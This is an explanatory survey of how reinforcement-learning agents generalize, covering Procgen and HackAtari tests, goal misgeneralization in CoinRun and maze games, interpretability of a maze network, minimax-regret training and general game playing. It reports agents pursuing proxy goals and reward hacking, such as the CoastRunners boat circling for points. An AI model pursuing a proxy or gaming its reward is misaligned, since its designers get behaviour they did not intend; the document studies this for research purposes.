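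*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compares agents with random play on the same levels and shows that a generalization gap can still be misleading. In Heist, which gives 10 points for the gem and nothing otherwise, PPO agents averaged 6.9 on their 200 training levels after 25 million steps, while random play averaged 3.5. On new levels, the agents averaged 3.0 and random play 3.2. The agents completed about 69% of the levels they trained on, but there is no sign that anything they learned carried over to new ones. In FruitBot, by contrast, agents averaged 22.9 on new levels after only 8 million steps, while random play averaged −2.7. These were fairly small training runs, but the original Procgen study's agents also scored close to random play on new Heist levels.

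Keshari also found that the way an agent picks its actions can reverse the conclusion about whether it copes with new levels. The tester can either draw each action at random according to the policy's probabilities or always take the most probable one. In Miner, the same trained networks averaged 5.9 on new levels with the first method and 0.6 with the second, while random play scored 1.2. The second method may do worse because an agent that always takes the most probable action can repeat the same mistake indefinitely. Nine of the eleven earlier Procgen codebases that tested on new levels never set this choice explicitly.

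### Atari games made easier

Procgen draws its test levels from the same generator as its training levels. The test levels are new to the agent but not out-of-distribution, because a different draw could have included them in training. Changing the game itself is a more demanding test.

An early example used the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. *Schema Networks* (2017) trained A3C, a reinforcement learning algorithm, on the standard game and tested it without further training on variants with the same physics, including one with a wall in the middle. A3C's policy did not work well on the variants. The paper's own system learned how objects affect one another, used this knowledge to aim for collisions that earned rewards, and outscored A3C on every variant. The comparison favored A3C, because its scores came from the best two of five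 training attempts, while the other system's average included all five.

An agent may score lower on a variant because the variant is harder than the original game. To avoid this problem, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used changes that should make a game easier for people, or at least no harder. Atari's source code is not public, so they altered the games by overwriting values in the console's memory during play. Their tool, HackAtari, offers more than 200 variations of over 30 games. They tested agents on 32 variations of 17 games. Each agent had first trained on the original game, in most cases for 200 million frames.

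They also recruited more than 120 people and gave each one a single game. The participants practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes for a score, and then played one variant for 15 minutes. In 13 of the 15 games, people did better on the variant than on the original. They did slightly worse on the Bank Heist variant, which added police cars that chase the player but also raised the rewards, and clearly worse on the Ms. Pac-Man variant, which had a different maze.

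IMPALA lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games, and the other algorithms generally lost more. The table gives typical scores before and after some of the changes.

| Game | Change | People | PPO | IMPALA | Random play after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent stands still while the ball approaches the player | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −21 |
| Freeway | Cars stand still | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 1 |
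| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 0 |
| Frostbite | Ice floes line up and stand still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 8 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball turn red | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | Shields move three pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 126 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 202 |

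Blüml and colleagues measure each player's change in performance as

[(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|,

where M and M′ are the player's scores before and after the change, and R and R′ are the scores of random play. In Pong this gives about +55% for people and −85% for PPO. But the people were beginners, with plenty of room to improve, and their final score of −12 was not far above PPO's −15. On the altered Breakout, IMPALA still scored more than seven times as much as they did. The measure describes how well a player's existing skill survives a change, and says nothing about who plays better.

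The comparison also favours people because they could use their 15 minutes with the variant to work out what had changed and adjust, whereas the agents' weights stayed fixed. People had also had more practice by the time they reached the variant. These advantages matter less because several of the changes only remove a danger or an obstacle, and a player shouldn't need to learn anything new to cross a road where the cars have stopped.

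The losses have more than one cause. When the experimenters turned all the bricks in Breakout red, PPO's score went from 391 to 413, but when they turned the paddle and ball red, it fell to 4. Neither change affected the rules, so the agent had probably lost track of the paddle and ball. In Freeway, PPO's score rose from 31 to 39 when the cars stopped at the edge of the road, but fell to 8 when they stood still elsewhere. Perhaps the agent had learned to wait for cars to pass and kept waiting for the parked ones.

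In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who tries to reach her joey and can punch monkeys for points on the way. Blüml and colleagues describe the agents' preference for fighting over rescuing as a misalignment with human goals. But the agents were trained to score points, so by that standard they had the right goal and had learned too few ways of reaching it.

Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that received information about the objects on the screen instead of the raw image. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, but most gameplay changes still did. The best of them, which used decision trees, lost less than 30% on nine of the 15 games.

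### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Pong is the clearest example of a shortcut, a cue that works in training but isn't what the task is about. Each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer opponent is a simple program that moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so its paddle is nearly always about level with the ball.

In Pong, an agent can learn to return the ball by lining its paddle up with either the ball or the opponent's paddle. In the unmodified game, both methods put the paddle in about the same place, so they earn about the same reward. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) found agents that relied on the opponent. Maps of which parts of the screen influence a network had not revealed this, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent that played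 as intended.

HackAtari separates the two methods by changing how the opponent moves. While the ball travels toward the agent, the program holds the opponent's paddle still by repeatedly resetting it to its previous position. Once the agent has hit the ball back, the opponent moves normally again. The ball's motion doesn't change, so an agent that tracks the ball should play as before.

In a game played to 21 points, PPO went from winning by 18 to losing by 15. DQN, another widely used algorithm, went from winning by 19 to losing by 15. IMPALA's winning margin fell only from 9 to 6, so agents do not inevitably learn the shortcut. Two other PPO agents, which saw the objects as simple masks without the background, still won by 12. The test meets Irpan and Song's condition for a fair benchmark because one policy, following the ball, is good in both versions.

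The drop in score shows that the agents depended on the opponent's normal behaviour. It is slightly weaker evidence that they were using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball, since an unfamiliar picture can also confuse a network, as the red ball did in Breakout. An experimenter could settle this by moving the opponent's paddle while the ball stays on course, and checking whether the agent's paddle follows the opponent's.

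### Goals that agree on every level

Testing on new levels is a good way to detect memorized layouts, as the Heist agents show, but it can't distinguish two goals that earn the same reward on every level the generator produces. In CoinRun the coin is always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "run to the right-hand end" are rewarded equally. An agent with either goal could complete 98% of new levels and have no generalization gap. Even two million such levels wouldn't show which goal the agent has, because that requires a level with the coin somewhere else, which a later experiment used.

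The kind of variation between levels therefore matters as much as the number of levels. In CoinRun-Platforms, a harder version from the original study, coins are scattered across the level and the character sometimes has to backtrack, so an agent that only ran right would miss many of them. Plunder goes further by changing which ships the player should sink and showing the current target in a corner of the screen. An agent that always fired at the same kind of ship would soon hit friendly ones. XLand, a later system, generates goals and rules as well as maps.

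In Pong, the opponent's paddle would follow the ball wherever a level generator started it, so varying the starting position can't show whether the agent relies on the ball or the paddle. To find out, the experimenter has to change how the opponent behaves.

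## When an agent fails after a change, has it lost its skill or kept the wrong goal?

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022; first version 2021) contains the first experiments to demonstrate goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a proxy goal even though its training reward was correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun to test whether trained agents were pursuing the coin or simply running right.

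An agent can also fail by losing its capability and no longer doing anything sensible. Its score drops in either case. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization may be the more dangerous failure, because an incapable agent can only cause accidents, while a capable one can use its skills to cause arbitrarily bad outcomes.

### The moved coin

The experimenters trained their agents with PPO, usually on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with the standard reward of 10 points for reaching the coin. They then tested the agents on changed levels, where the coin was in a random place the agent could reach.

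The agents still got through the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end. The goal "move right" would explain this, but so would "go to the wall", because in training the coin always lay next to a wall. To distinguish between these goals, the experimenters made a small rule change that let the agent pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right through it every time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the agent as going to the coin's original location, but "move right" fits this result better.

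PPO trains a critic alongside the policy to estimate how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and in a typical run through the permeable wall, they peaked just before the agent reached it. Across 950 images, whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to the estimates. The policy had therefore learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall, so a single agent can contain two different proxies.

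Langosco and colleagues also found that randomizing the coin's position in 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it, and that randomizing it in more levels helped further. Even agents trained without any such levels missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have, so the coin probably had some influence on them.

### Cheese, lines and keys

The second game was a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese at random places within a region around the corner. Agents found the cheese more often as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large. This is surprising because going to the corner no longer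 guaranteed a reward in training.

In another version of the maze, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so it could not rely on going to a fixed location. In the test, it could choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line was in the way. This is a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things.

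In the keys-and-chests game, which the experimenters adapted from Procgen's Heist, each key opens one chest and only opening chests earns a reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so the agent needed only half the keys. The trained agent still went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen. Collecting keys was a means to the intended goal of opening chests, and the agent kept pursuing this proxy when more keys were no longer useful.

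An agent can also fixate on a means because the reward is wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses an agent that played the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with a reward function learned from human feedback. The agent had to climb a ladder to get a key, but the learned function already rewarded it for being at the top of the ladder, so it stayed there indefinitely. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a similar case in the boat race CoastRunners, where the game gave points for hitting targets. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared, and scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

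The score under the training reward separates these cases from goal misgeneralization:

| Failure | Skill | Score under the training reward | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of capability | Lost | Low | The agent gets stuck or wanders |
| Goal misgeneralization | Kept | Low after the shift | The agent runs past the moved coin |
| Badly specified reward | Kept | High | The boat circles in the lagoon |

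### Two agents with the same score

Suppose that two agents each play 100 CoinRun levels with the coin moved. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Collects the coin | 20 | 20 |
| Dies or gets stuck before reaching the coin | 72 | 4 |
| Passes the coin, then dies or gets stuck | 3 | 6 |
| Passes the coin and reaches the far wall | 5 | 70 |

Both agents average 2 points per level out of a possible 10. But agent A got as far as the coin in only 28 levels and took it in 20 of them (71%), while agent B got that far in 96 levels and took it in 21% of them. It looks as if A goes for the coin when it survives long enough, whereas B usually runs past it.

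A few more measurements would make this conclusion safer. If A also dies in most ordinary levels, it never had the skill. If an agent that trained with coins in random places also dies in most of these levels, the levels may just be harder. B might skip coins because it lacks the skill to jump onto the ledges where they lie. To check this, the experimenter should also try coins on flat ground. The experimenter could also replay the levels with the coin hidden from B. If B still touches the coin's position in about 20 of them, it was collecting coins by accident.

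Another way to check is to score the agent by the suspected proxy. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues did this with their own versions of the maze games in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). Their agents did well in ordinary levels. In levels where the true goal and the proxy conflicted, the agents scored badly under the true reward but highly under the proxy, so they had kept their skill.

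Langosco and colleagues proposed a more general test, which compares two explanations of the path τ that a policy takes. Either the path comes from an agent pursuing some reward function R, or it comes from a "device" d, which follows a fixed table of responses to what it observes. The probability of the path under each explanation is an average over all the candidates,

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d),

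where η is the weight given to each candidate in advance. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the changed environment while p_agt is larger than p_dev on average.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) applied the test to a 20×20 grid. For paths that led straight to the goal's old location, the test put the probability that they came from an agent at over 99.9%. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route, it put the probability at about 7%. Both answers are right, but a program generated the paths to fit these descriptions, and the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments. The paper also points out that its definition doesn't specify what counts as low reward. In a game like CoinRun, counting outcomes is more practical.

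### When two goals always coincide

More training levels of the same kind would not have made the agent choose the coin. Let R pay for reaching the coin and R′ for reaching the right-hand end. In ordinary CoinRun levels the two happen together, so for every policy π and every training level θ,

V^R(π; θ) = V^R′(π; θ),

where V is the expected total reward. Training changes the policy only in response to the rewards it earns. A designer who wanted the coin and a designer who wanted the right-hand end would therefore have made exactly the same changes to the network.

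Something other than the reward, such as the network's design or the training algorithm, must determine what the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that depend on simpler features or are achieved more often than the intended goal. Keys fit this description, because an agent that counts each key as a success gets feedback sooner than one that counts only chests.

It is hard to predict which features an agent will find simpler. In the maze with the line and the gem, the agent followed colour rather than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained networks to find coloured shapes in mazes, and shape usually mattered more than colour. Both teams used PPO and networks that process images in much the same way, so the difference may lie in the particular shapes and colours.

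### What the word "goal" commits us to

Langosco and colleagues use "goal" for a pattern in behaviour. An agent has the goal of moving right, in this sense, if it acts as an agent competently pursuing that goal would. Saying that an agent has a particular goal is still a substantial claim, because it predicts what the agent will do in levels that nobody has tried. A new level can prove the claim wrong, as the permeable wall did for the claim that the agent's goal was "go to the wall".

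Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticize a related definition, under which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is optimizing for that goal. In a maze with no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so we can't learn from a mouse's behaviour there whether it wants any. If a mouse runs to the cheese, its goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. We can always add another detail to a goal, and the behaviour seen so far may fit the goal with or without that detail. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits a system.

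This is a good objection to the idea that a test could identify an agent's one true goal. It is a weaker objection to the coin experiment, where the experimenters had only a few specific goals to tell apart and could build levels in which those goals led to different behaviour. "Move right" may well be too coarse a description of the agent, but it is clearly better than "get the coin".

An agent can also miss its target because it is wrong about where things are. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) accounts for this by decoding a language model's internal map of a grid world and checking whether its moves make sense on that map. If an agent walks efficiently to the wrong place because it believes the goal is there, its belief is wrong, but its behavior can look just like that of an agent with the wrong goal.

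### Goals and cues inside the maze network

Some researchers have looked inside a network to find out whether it contains anything like a goal. The network might represent a target and choose moves to get there, or it might have learned many separate rules, such as "go up in a place like this", that usually led to cheese in training.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied one of the networks from the original maze experiment. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5×5 area at the top right. They tested the network in about 5,000 mazes with the cheese elsewhere, each with a square where the paths to the cheese and to the corner split. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so neither "get the cheese" nor "go to the corner" describes its behavior well.

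The network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so always predicting that it would was right that often. A statistical model using three distances in the maze predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after accounting for path length. Cheese behind a wall may be close on the screen but a long walk away, so a mouse that considered only path length would not behave like this. The researchers concluded that seeing the cheese nearby makes the mouse pursue it.

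The researchers then examined a layer about halfway through the network. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers. In 11 of the channels, high numbers marked the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced these channels with their values from another maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's most likely move where the paths split changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the move changed in only 11%. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 numbers to a high value often drew the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze.

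The 11 channels seem to hold a goal that an experimenter can move. But moving the real cheese steered the mouse better than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese. It is also unclear whether these channels hold a goal or only a perception of the cheese. Mini and colleagues made the mouse less likely to go to the cheese by subtracting the network's response to it, and this often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network.

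*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a student project on the same network, further supports the idea of separate cues. It found a channel near the output that makes the mouse go up. When this channel was highly active in mazes like those in training, the cheese was almost always up. In other mazes with the same high activity, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time but usually didn't find the cheese. Switching the channel off in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner raised the share in which the mouse found it from 40% to 52%. This was likely to help because these mazes rarely require going up, but the result still shows that a single misfiring cue causes part of the failure.

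Other networks may be closer to having a target and a plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The researchers decoded plans for the whole board from the agent's internal state, and some were complete solutions to the level. The plans often contained mistakes, which the researchers suspect are intermediate steps of the agent's planning. A careless push in Sokoban can make the level unsolvable, so planning may be more useful there than in a maze.

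The two views are easier to reconcile if an agent's goals can be built out of cues. Brown and Young trained 12 agents to find one coloured shape each, and then trained copies of them to find a second, which gave 108 agents in all. They offered every agent 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair. If A and B have scores s_A and s_B, the model they fitted gives the probability of choosing A as

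P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

A single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the pairs held out from fitting. The agents never had to choose between two rewarded objects in training, but their choices were mostly consistent, as we would expect if they had preferences.

Brown and Young could predict many of these preferences by adding up values for an object's shape and colour. A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how an old goal can persist after new training. Suppose training raises the total value of the rewarded object to 4 and splits any increase equally between its two features. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. If the agent then trains on a red ring, red already contributes 2, so training adds only 2 more, raising red to 3 and ring to 1. The agent now values the red ring at 4 and the red cross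 at 5, so it still prefers the cross even though it has just trained on the ring.

The real agents behaved broadly like this. They still valued features of the first goal after the second stage, and a feature shared by both goals stopped them from learning much about the new one. The full model uses 57 adjustable numbers for 298 agents, including some that trained with distracting objects in the maze. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the order seems to matter less than which goals the agent trained on. Brown and Young used one type of network and trained each agent only once.

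### Training on the levels that separate the goals

Including a few training levels where the proxy fails may not be enough to teach an agent the right goal. Suppose the cheese gives a reward of 1 and lies away from the corner in 1% of training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner averages 0.99 if it never comes across the cheese in those levels, while a perfect agent averages 1. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible average could produce either agent.

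Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training for minimax regret instead. An agent's regret in a level is the reward it missed,

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

and an adversary chooses the levels on which this regret is largest. For the mouse that always goes to the corner, the adversary would pick only levels with the cheese somewhere else. The mouse's average regret would then be 1 instead of 0.01, and training could no longer overlook the problem.

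Training an agent to minimize its worst-case regret provably works in an idealized setting. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, wherever the cheese is. Ordinary training has no such guarantee, because a policy that pursues the proxy can still be within ε of the best average if the levels that separate the proxy from the intended goal make up a share of ε or less. The proof assumes that the adversary can find or generate these separating levels, and that the reward is correct in them.

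In practice, the adversary has to find the levels and estimate the regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two existing methods. One stores high-regret levels and replays them, and the other also makes edited copies of them. They compared both with ordinary training on three small maze games, varying the share of separating levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

When the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training taught agents the wrong goal unless about 10% of levels separated the two goals. Both regret-based methods worked at 1%, and some versions worked with even less. In a game where the cheese was usually on a dish, ordinary training needed only about 1%, and the regret-based methods again needed less. Langosco and colleagues had got good results with 2% in CoinRun, so the share an agent needs depends on the game.

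In the third game, which had keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. The researchers estimated regret by comparing the agent's current score in a level with the best score it had ever achieved there. Levels with few chests rarely produce a high score by luck, so the agent's best score stayed low and its regret seemed small. As a result, the adversary chose the wrong levels. When a program calculated the best possible score exactly, the method that edits levels was robust in all three games at every nonzero share of separating levels that the researchers tried. When there were no separating levels, it could succeed only if its edits could create some.

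In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) tried to correct the goal by changing the reward. They paused a maze agent's training after two-thirds of its 75 million steps and showed sample runs to GPT-4 Turbo. In 80% of queries, the response identified that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. They then had GPT-4 Turbo compare pairs of the agent's runs in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. They used these comparisons to build a new reward for the rest of the training, which took place in the original mazes.

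The new reward improved the agent's test scores for seven of the ten sizes of cheese region tested and made no difference for the other three. It didn't help when the cheese was always in exactly the same corner. We would expect this, because if all the cheese is in the corner, even a perfect reward for finding cheese is given only there, so the two rewards are equal.

These methods need a person or program to come up with situations where the goals differ. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes a way to check for goals that nobody has thought of. The designer writes many imperfect criteria, each covering one aspect of the intended behaviour, trains the agent on some of them and tests it on the rest. An agent that has only learned to satisfy the training criteria should do badly on the others. This can work only if the criteria fail in different ways. If they all rewarded running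 right, an agent that had only learned to run right would do well on the held-back criteria too.

### Asking for help

Another approach is to let an agent with the wrong goal ask a supervisor for help when it meets something unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent on ordinary levels and a second, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with the coin moved, and whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its next action.

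In one group of methods, the agent asked for help when it was uncertain about its next action. All of these methods helped it get more coins, even when it asked rarely. But it asked mostly at the far wall, after it had passed the coin, and hardly ever when it met the coin in the middle of a level. Trinh and colleagues also tried a separate program that detects unusual observations, using either the screen image or the agent's internal summary of it. Using this program and asking at random moments worked about equally well, and both were clearly better than relying on the agent's uncertainty. An agent that asks at random gets some of its help early in the level, when there is still time to reach the coin.

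To see how much better the timing could be, the researchers trained two controllers directly on the changed levels to decide when the expert should take over. Both did far better than the other methods. The controller that received the screen image called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The controller that received only the agent's internal summary called the expert more often without a coin in view (13.4% of the time) than with one (6.1%). It had learned to call the expert near ledges, where coins often lay.

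The researchers suspect that the agent's internal summary doesn't represent the coin. The summary came from the network's second-to-last layer, so earlier layers might still represent it. But if that information is lost before the agent chooses an action, a method that relies on the agent's uncertainty is unlikely to detect that the coin has moved. *YRC-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark for this kind of cooperation, also lets the agent take control back from the expert, but the agent still has to recognize when it needs help.

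## Can a program play any game whose rules it is given?

The CoinRun and maze agents had to learn their goals from rewards, and many of them learned the wrong ones. A general game player doesn't have this problem, because the rules file it receives includes the conditions for winning. It still has to work out how to play well, usually within minutes.

### The competition

Stanford's Logic Group started the International General Game Playing Competition in 2005. *The International General Game Playing Competition* (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013) describes how a server sends each program the complete rules in GDL, its role in the game, and two time limits. The "start clock" gives the program time to study the rules, and the "play clock" limits each move. IEEE Spectrum's *Building AI to Play by Any Rules* gives the start clock as 5 or 10 minutes and the play clock as one minute. No human may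 help once the rules arrive.

The organisers often chose variants of familiar games, such as checkers on a cylindrical board or tic-tac-toe on nine boards in parallel. They also scrambled every name in the file except GDL's keywords. A program could find out which moves were legal and what counted as winning, but it couldn't search for the word "checkers" and use a strategy its developers had prepared.

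Between 10 and 15 programs entered each year, and the best eight reached the finals. In some years, the winner also played a demonstration match against a person. The person won the first of these matches, and the programs won all the later ones up to 2012.

### Heuristics from the rules

Most games are too big to search to the end, so the first entrants looked a few moves ahead and then estimated how good the resulting position was. A chess program bases that estimate on expert knowledge, such as the value of a queen, but nobody could supply such knowledge for a game that was new to the program. ClunePlayer, which won in 2005, derived its estimate from the rules instead.

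*Heuristic Evaluation Functions for General Game Playing* (Clune, 2007) illustrates the method with cylinder checkers, where the left and right edges of the board join and the payoff depends on the difference in piece counts at the end. The program scans the rules for expressions it can turn into numbers. For example, an expression for a black king on some cell becomes the number of black kings. The program then plays random moves and favours numbers that change gradually, since a number that changes sharply from move to move is a poor guide to who is ahead. Finally, it checks which numbers affect the payoff and which affect the moves available.

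After ten minutes of analysis, the program had these formulas for red:

P = 50 + 10 × (all red pieces − all black pieces)

C = 0.087 × (red kings − black kings) + 0.042 × (ordinary red pieces − ordinary black pieces)

P estimates the final payoff on a scale from 0 to 100. C estimates red's advantage in available moves, which Clune calls control, on a scale from −1 to 1. With T as the estimated probability that the game is over, the value of a position is

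v = T × P + (1 − T) × [0.659 × (50 + 50C) + 0.341 × P].

The weights 0.659 and 0.341 reflect how gradually control and payoff change. If red is one ordinary piece ahead with 40 steps left, then P = 60, C = 0.042 and T = 0.003, so v is about 54.8, compared with 50 for an even position.

An earlier version of ClunePlayer lost the final of the 2006 competition to a program called Fluxplayer. Genesereth and Björnsson report that ClunePlayer gave a heavy weight to restricting its opponent's moves. The game was a checkers variant in which players must capture when they can, so the best way to restrict the opponent was to offer it a piece. ClunePlayer sacrificed one piece after another, usually with no chance to recapture. The 2007 formulas wouldn't favour these sacrifices, because losing a piece lowers both P and C.

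ClunePlayer's failure resembles goal misgeneralization, since the program skilfully pursued a proxy that often goes along with winning. But it derived this proxy from the game it was about to play rather than from an older one. The correct goal was in its file throughout. It used the proxy because it couldn't search far enough to reach the end of the game, where the real payoffs are.

### Monte Carlo tree search

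CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won in 2007, 2008 and 2012 without estimating positions at all. Björnsson and Finnsson (2009), in *CADIAPLAYER*, explain that it plays out a large number of complete games in simulation and scores them with the payoffs in the rules. It keeps its results in a tree of positions, which grows with each simulated game in four steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program follows moves through the tree. In each position it picks the move with the best balance between a good average result and few previous tries.
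2. **Expansion.** When it reaches a position that isn't in the tree, it adds that position.
3. **Simulation.** It plays from there to the end of the game, choosing moves at random unless it has learned some guidance from earlier simulations.
4. **Backpropagation.** It looks up the payoffs in the rules and uses them to update the average result of every move it chose in the tree.

For the selection step, CadiaPlayer uses a formula called UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". In position s, it picks the move a with the largest value of

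Q(s, a) + C × √(ln N(s) / N(s, a)).

Here Q(s, a) is the average payoff of the simulated games in which the program chose move a in position s, N(s) is the number of times it has visited s, and N(s, a) is the number of times it has tried a there. The second term is a bonus for moves with few tries, and the constant C (unrelated to Clune's control) sets its size. The program tries every move once before it uses the formula.

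Suppose the program has simulated 100 games from a position, 80 with move A and 20 with move B. On a scale where a win is 1, A averages 0.60 and B averages 0.50. With C = 1, the formula gives

A: 0.60 + √(ln 100 / 80) = 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84

B: 0.50 + √(ln 100 / 20) = 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98

The next simulation therefore uses B, even though A has done better so far. If B keeps averaging 0.50, its bonus shrinks, and the program returns to A after 21 more games. With C = 0.25, A's total would be 0.66 and B's 0.62, so the program would stay with A. Björnsson and Finnsson note that the best value of C varies widely between games and between programs. When the time for a move runs out, CadiaPlayer plays the move with the highest average.

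By 2013 nearly every general game player used some form of this search. It is especially useful for unfamiliar games because it can work without an evaluation function. Björnsson and Finnsson warned that an automatically learned function may miss essential features of a game and, in the worst case, make the program pursue the wrong objectives, much as happened with ClunePlayer in 2006.

### What a new game changes for a search program

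Misère tic-tac-toe shows how easily such a program adapts to a rule change. In the position from earlier, O can either complete the top row or play in the bottom left corner, which forces X to complete the right-hand column. The program needs only one simulated game for each move to choose between them. Under the ordinary rules, completing the row scores 1 and playing in the corner scores 0. With the misère file, the scores are reversed, so the program plays in the corner.

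CadiaPlayer isn't trained on earlier games, so a new game is hardly a distribution shift for it. It starts each match with an empty search tree and takes both the legal moves and the payoffs from the new rules file, so it can't carry over a goal from an old game. However, its developers chose its constants and general tricks with games in mind, and those choices may work badly in a strange enough game.

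Judging moves by random simulated games makes play weaker. Suppose a move allows 20 replies, and the opponent wins with one and loses with the other 19. If replies are random, the move wins 95% of simulated games on average, although a competent opponent would refute it every time. The search tree corrects this once the program has simulated enough games to identify the opponent's best reply, but time may run out first. At the speed Piette and colleagues measured for chess in GDL, a program can simulate about four games in a minute. Translating the rules into faster code helps a great deal, but Finnsson and Björnsson wrote in a later paper that chess-like games had still proved quite challenging for players of this kind.

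Some unfamiliar games are also harder for a search program than they need to be, because the program misses their structure. Genesereth and Björnsson give the example of a game made of two independent games. If each offers nine moves and a player moves in both at once, the program considers 81 combinations, although a person would see that the two can be played separately. Researchers had published methods for spotting such structure by 2013, but no program had yet used them effectively in the competition.

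A trained network like AlphaZero's can partly compensate for this weakness by reducing the number of simulations the search needs. But researchers usually train a new network when they apply AlphaZero to another game, because the old one would still favor moves it learned for the previous game.

### Language models that write the rules as code

A search program can't use rules written for people until somebody turns them into code. Researchers now use language models to do this. The result is a code world model, a program that simulates the game. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on getting small models to write such programs, lists the functions each program needs. These include functions for the legal moves, the effect of each move and the final payoffs, which correspond to L, T and U in a game's formal description.

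Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of a game and records of five games played at random. The model wrote a Python version of the game, and the researchers' system checked the code against every step of the recorded games. When a check failed, the model received the error and tried again, up to 500 times. A tree search then used the finished code to choose moves, running 1,000 simulations for each one.

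The tests covered ten games, four of them invented for the study so that they could not have appeared in the model's training text. For the five games without hidden information, the code reproduced at least 99.9% of the steps in new test games. Even the invented chess variant needed only about five calls to the model.

They then matched the search against Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly, with 100 games in each seat:

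| Game | Search won | Search lost | Draws | Wins by forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Generalized chess (invented) | 200 | 0 | 0 | 189 |
| Connect Four | 200 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe (invented) | 182 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 | 0 | 195 | 0 |

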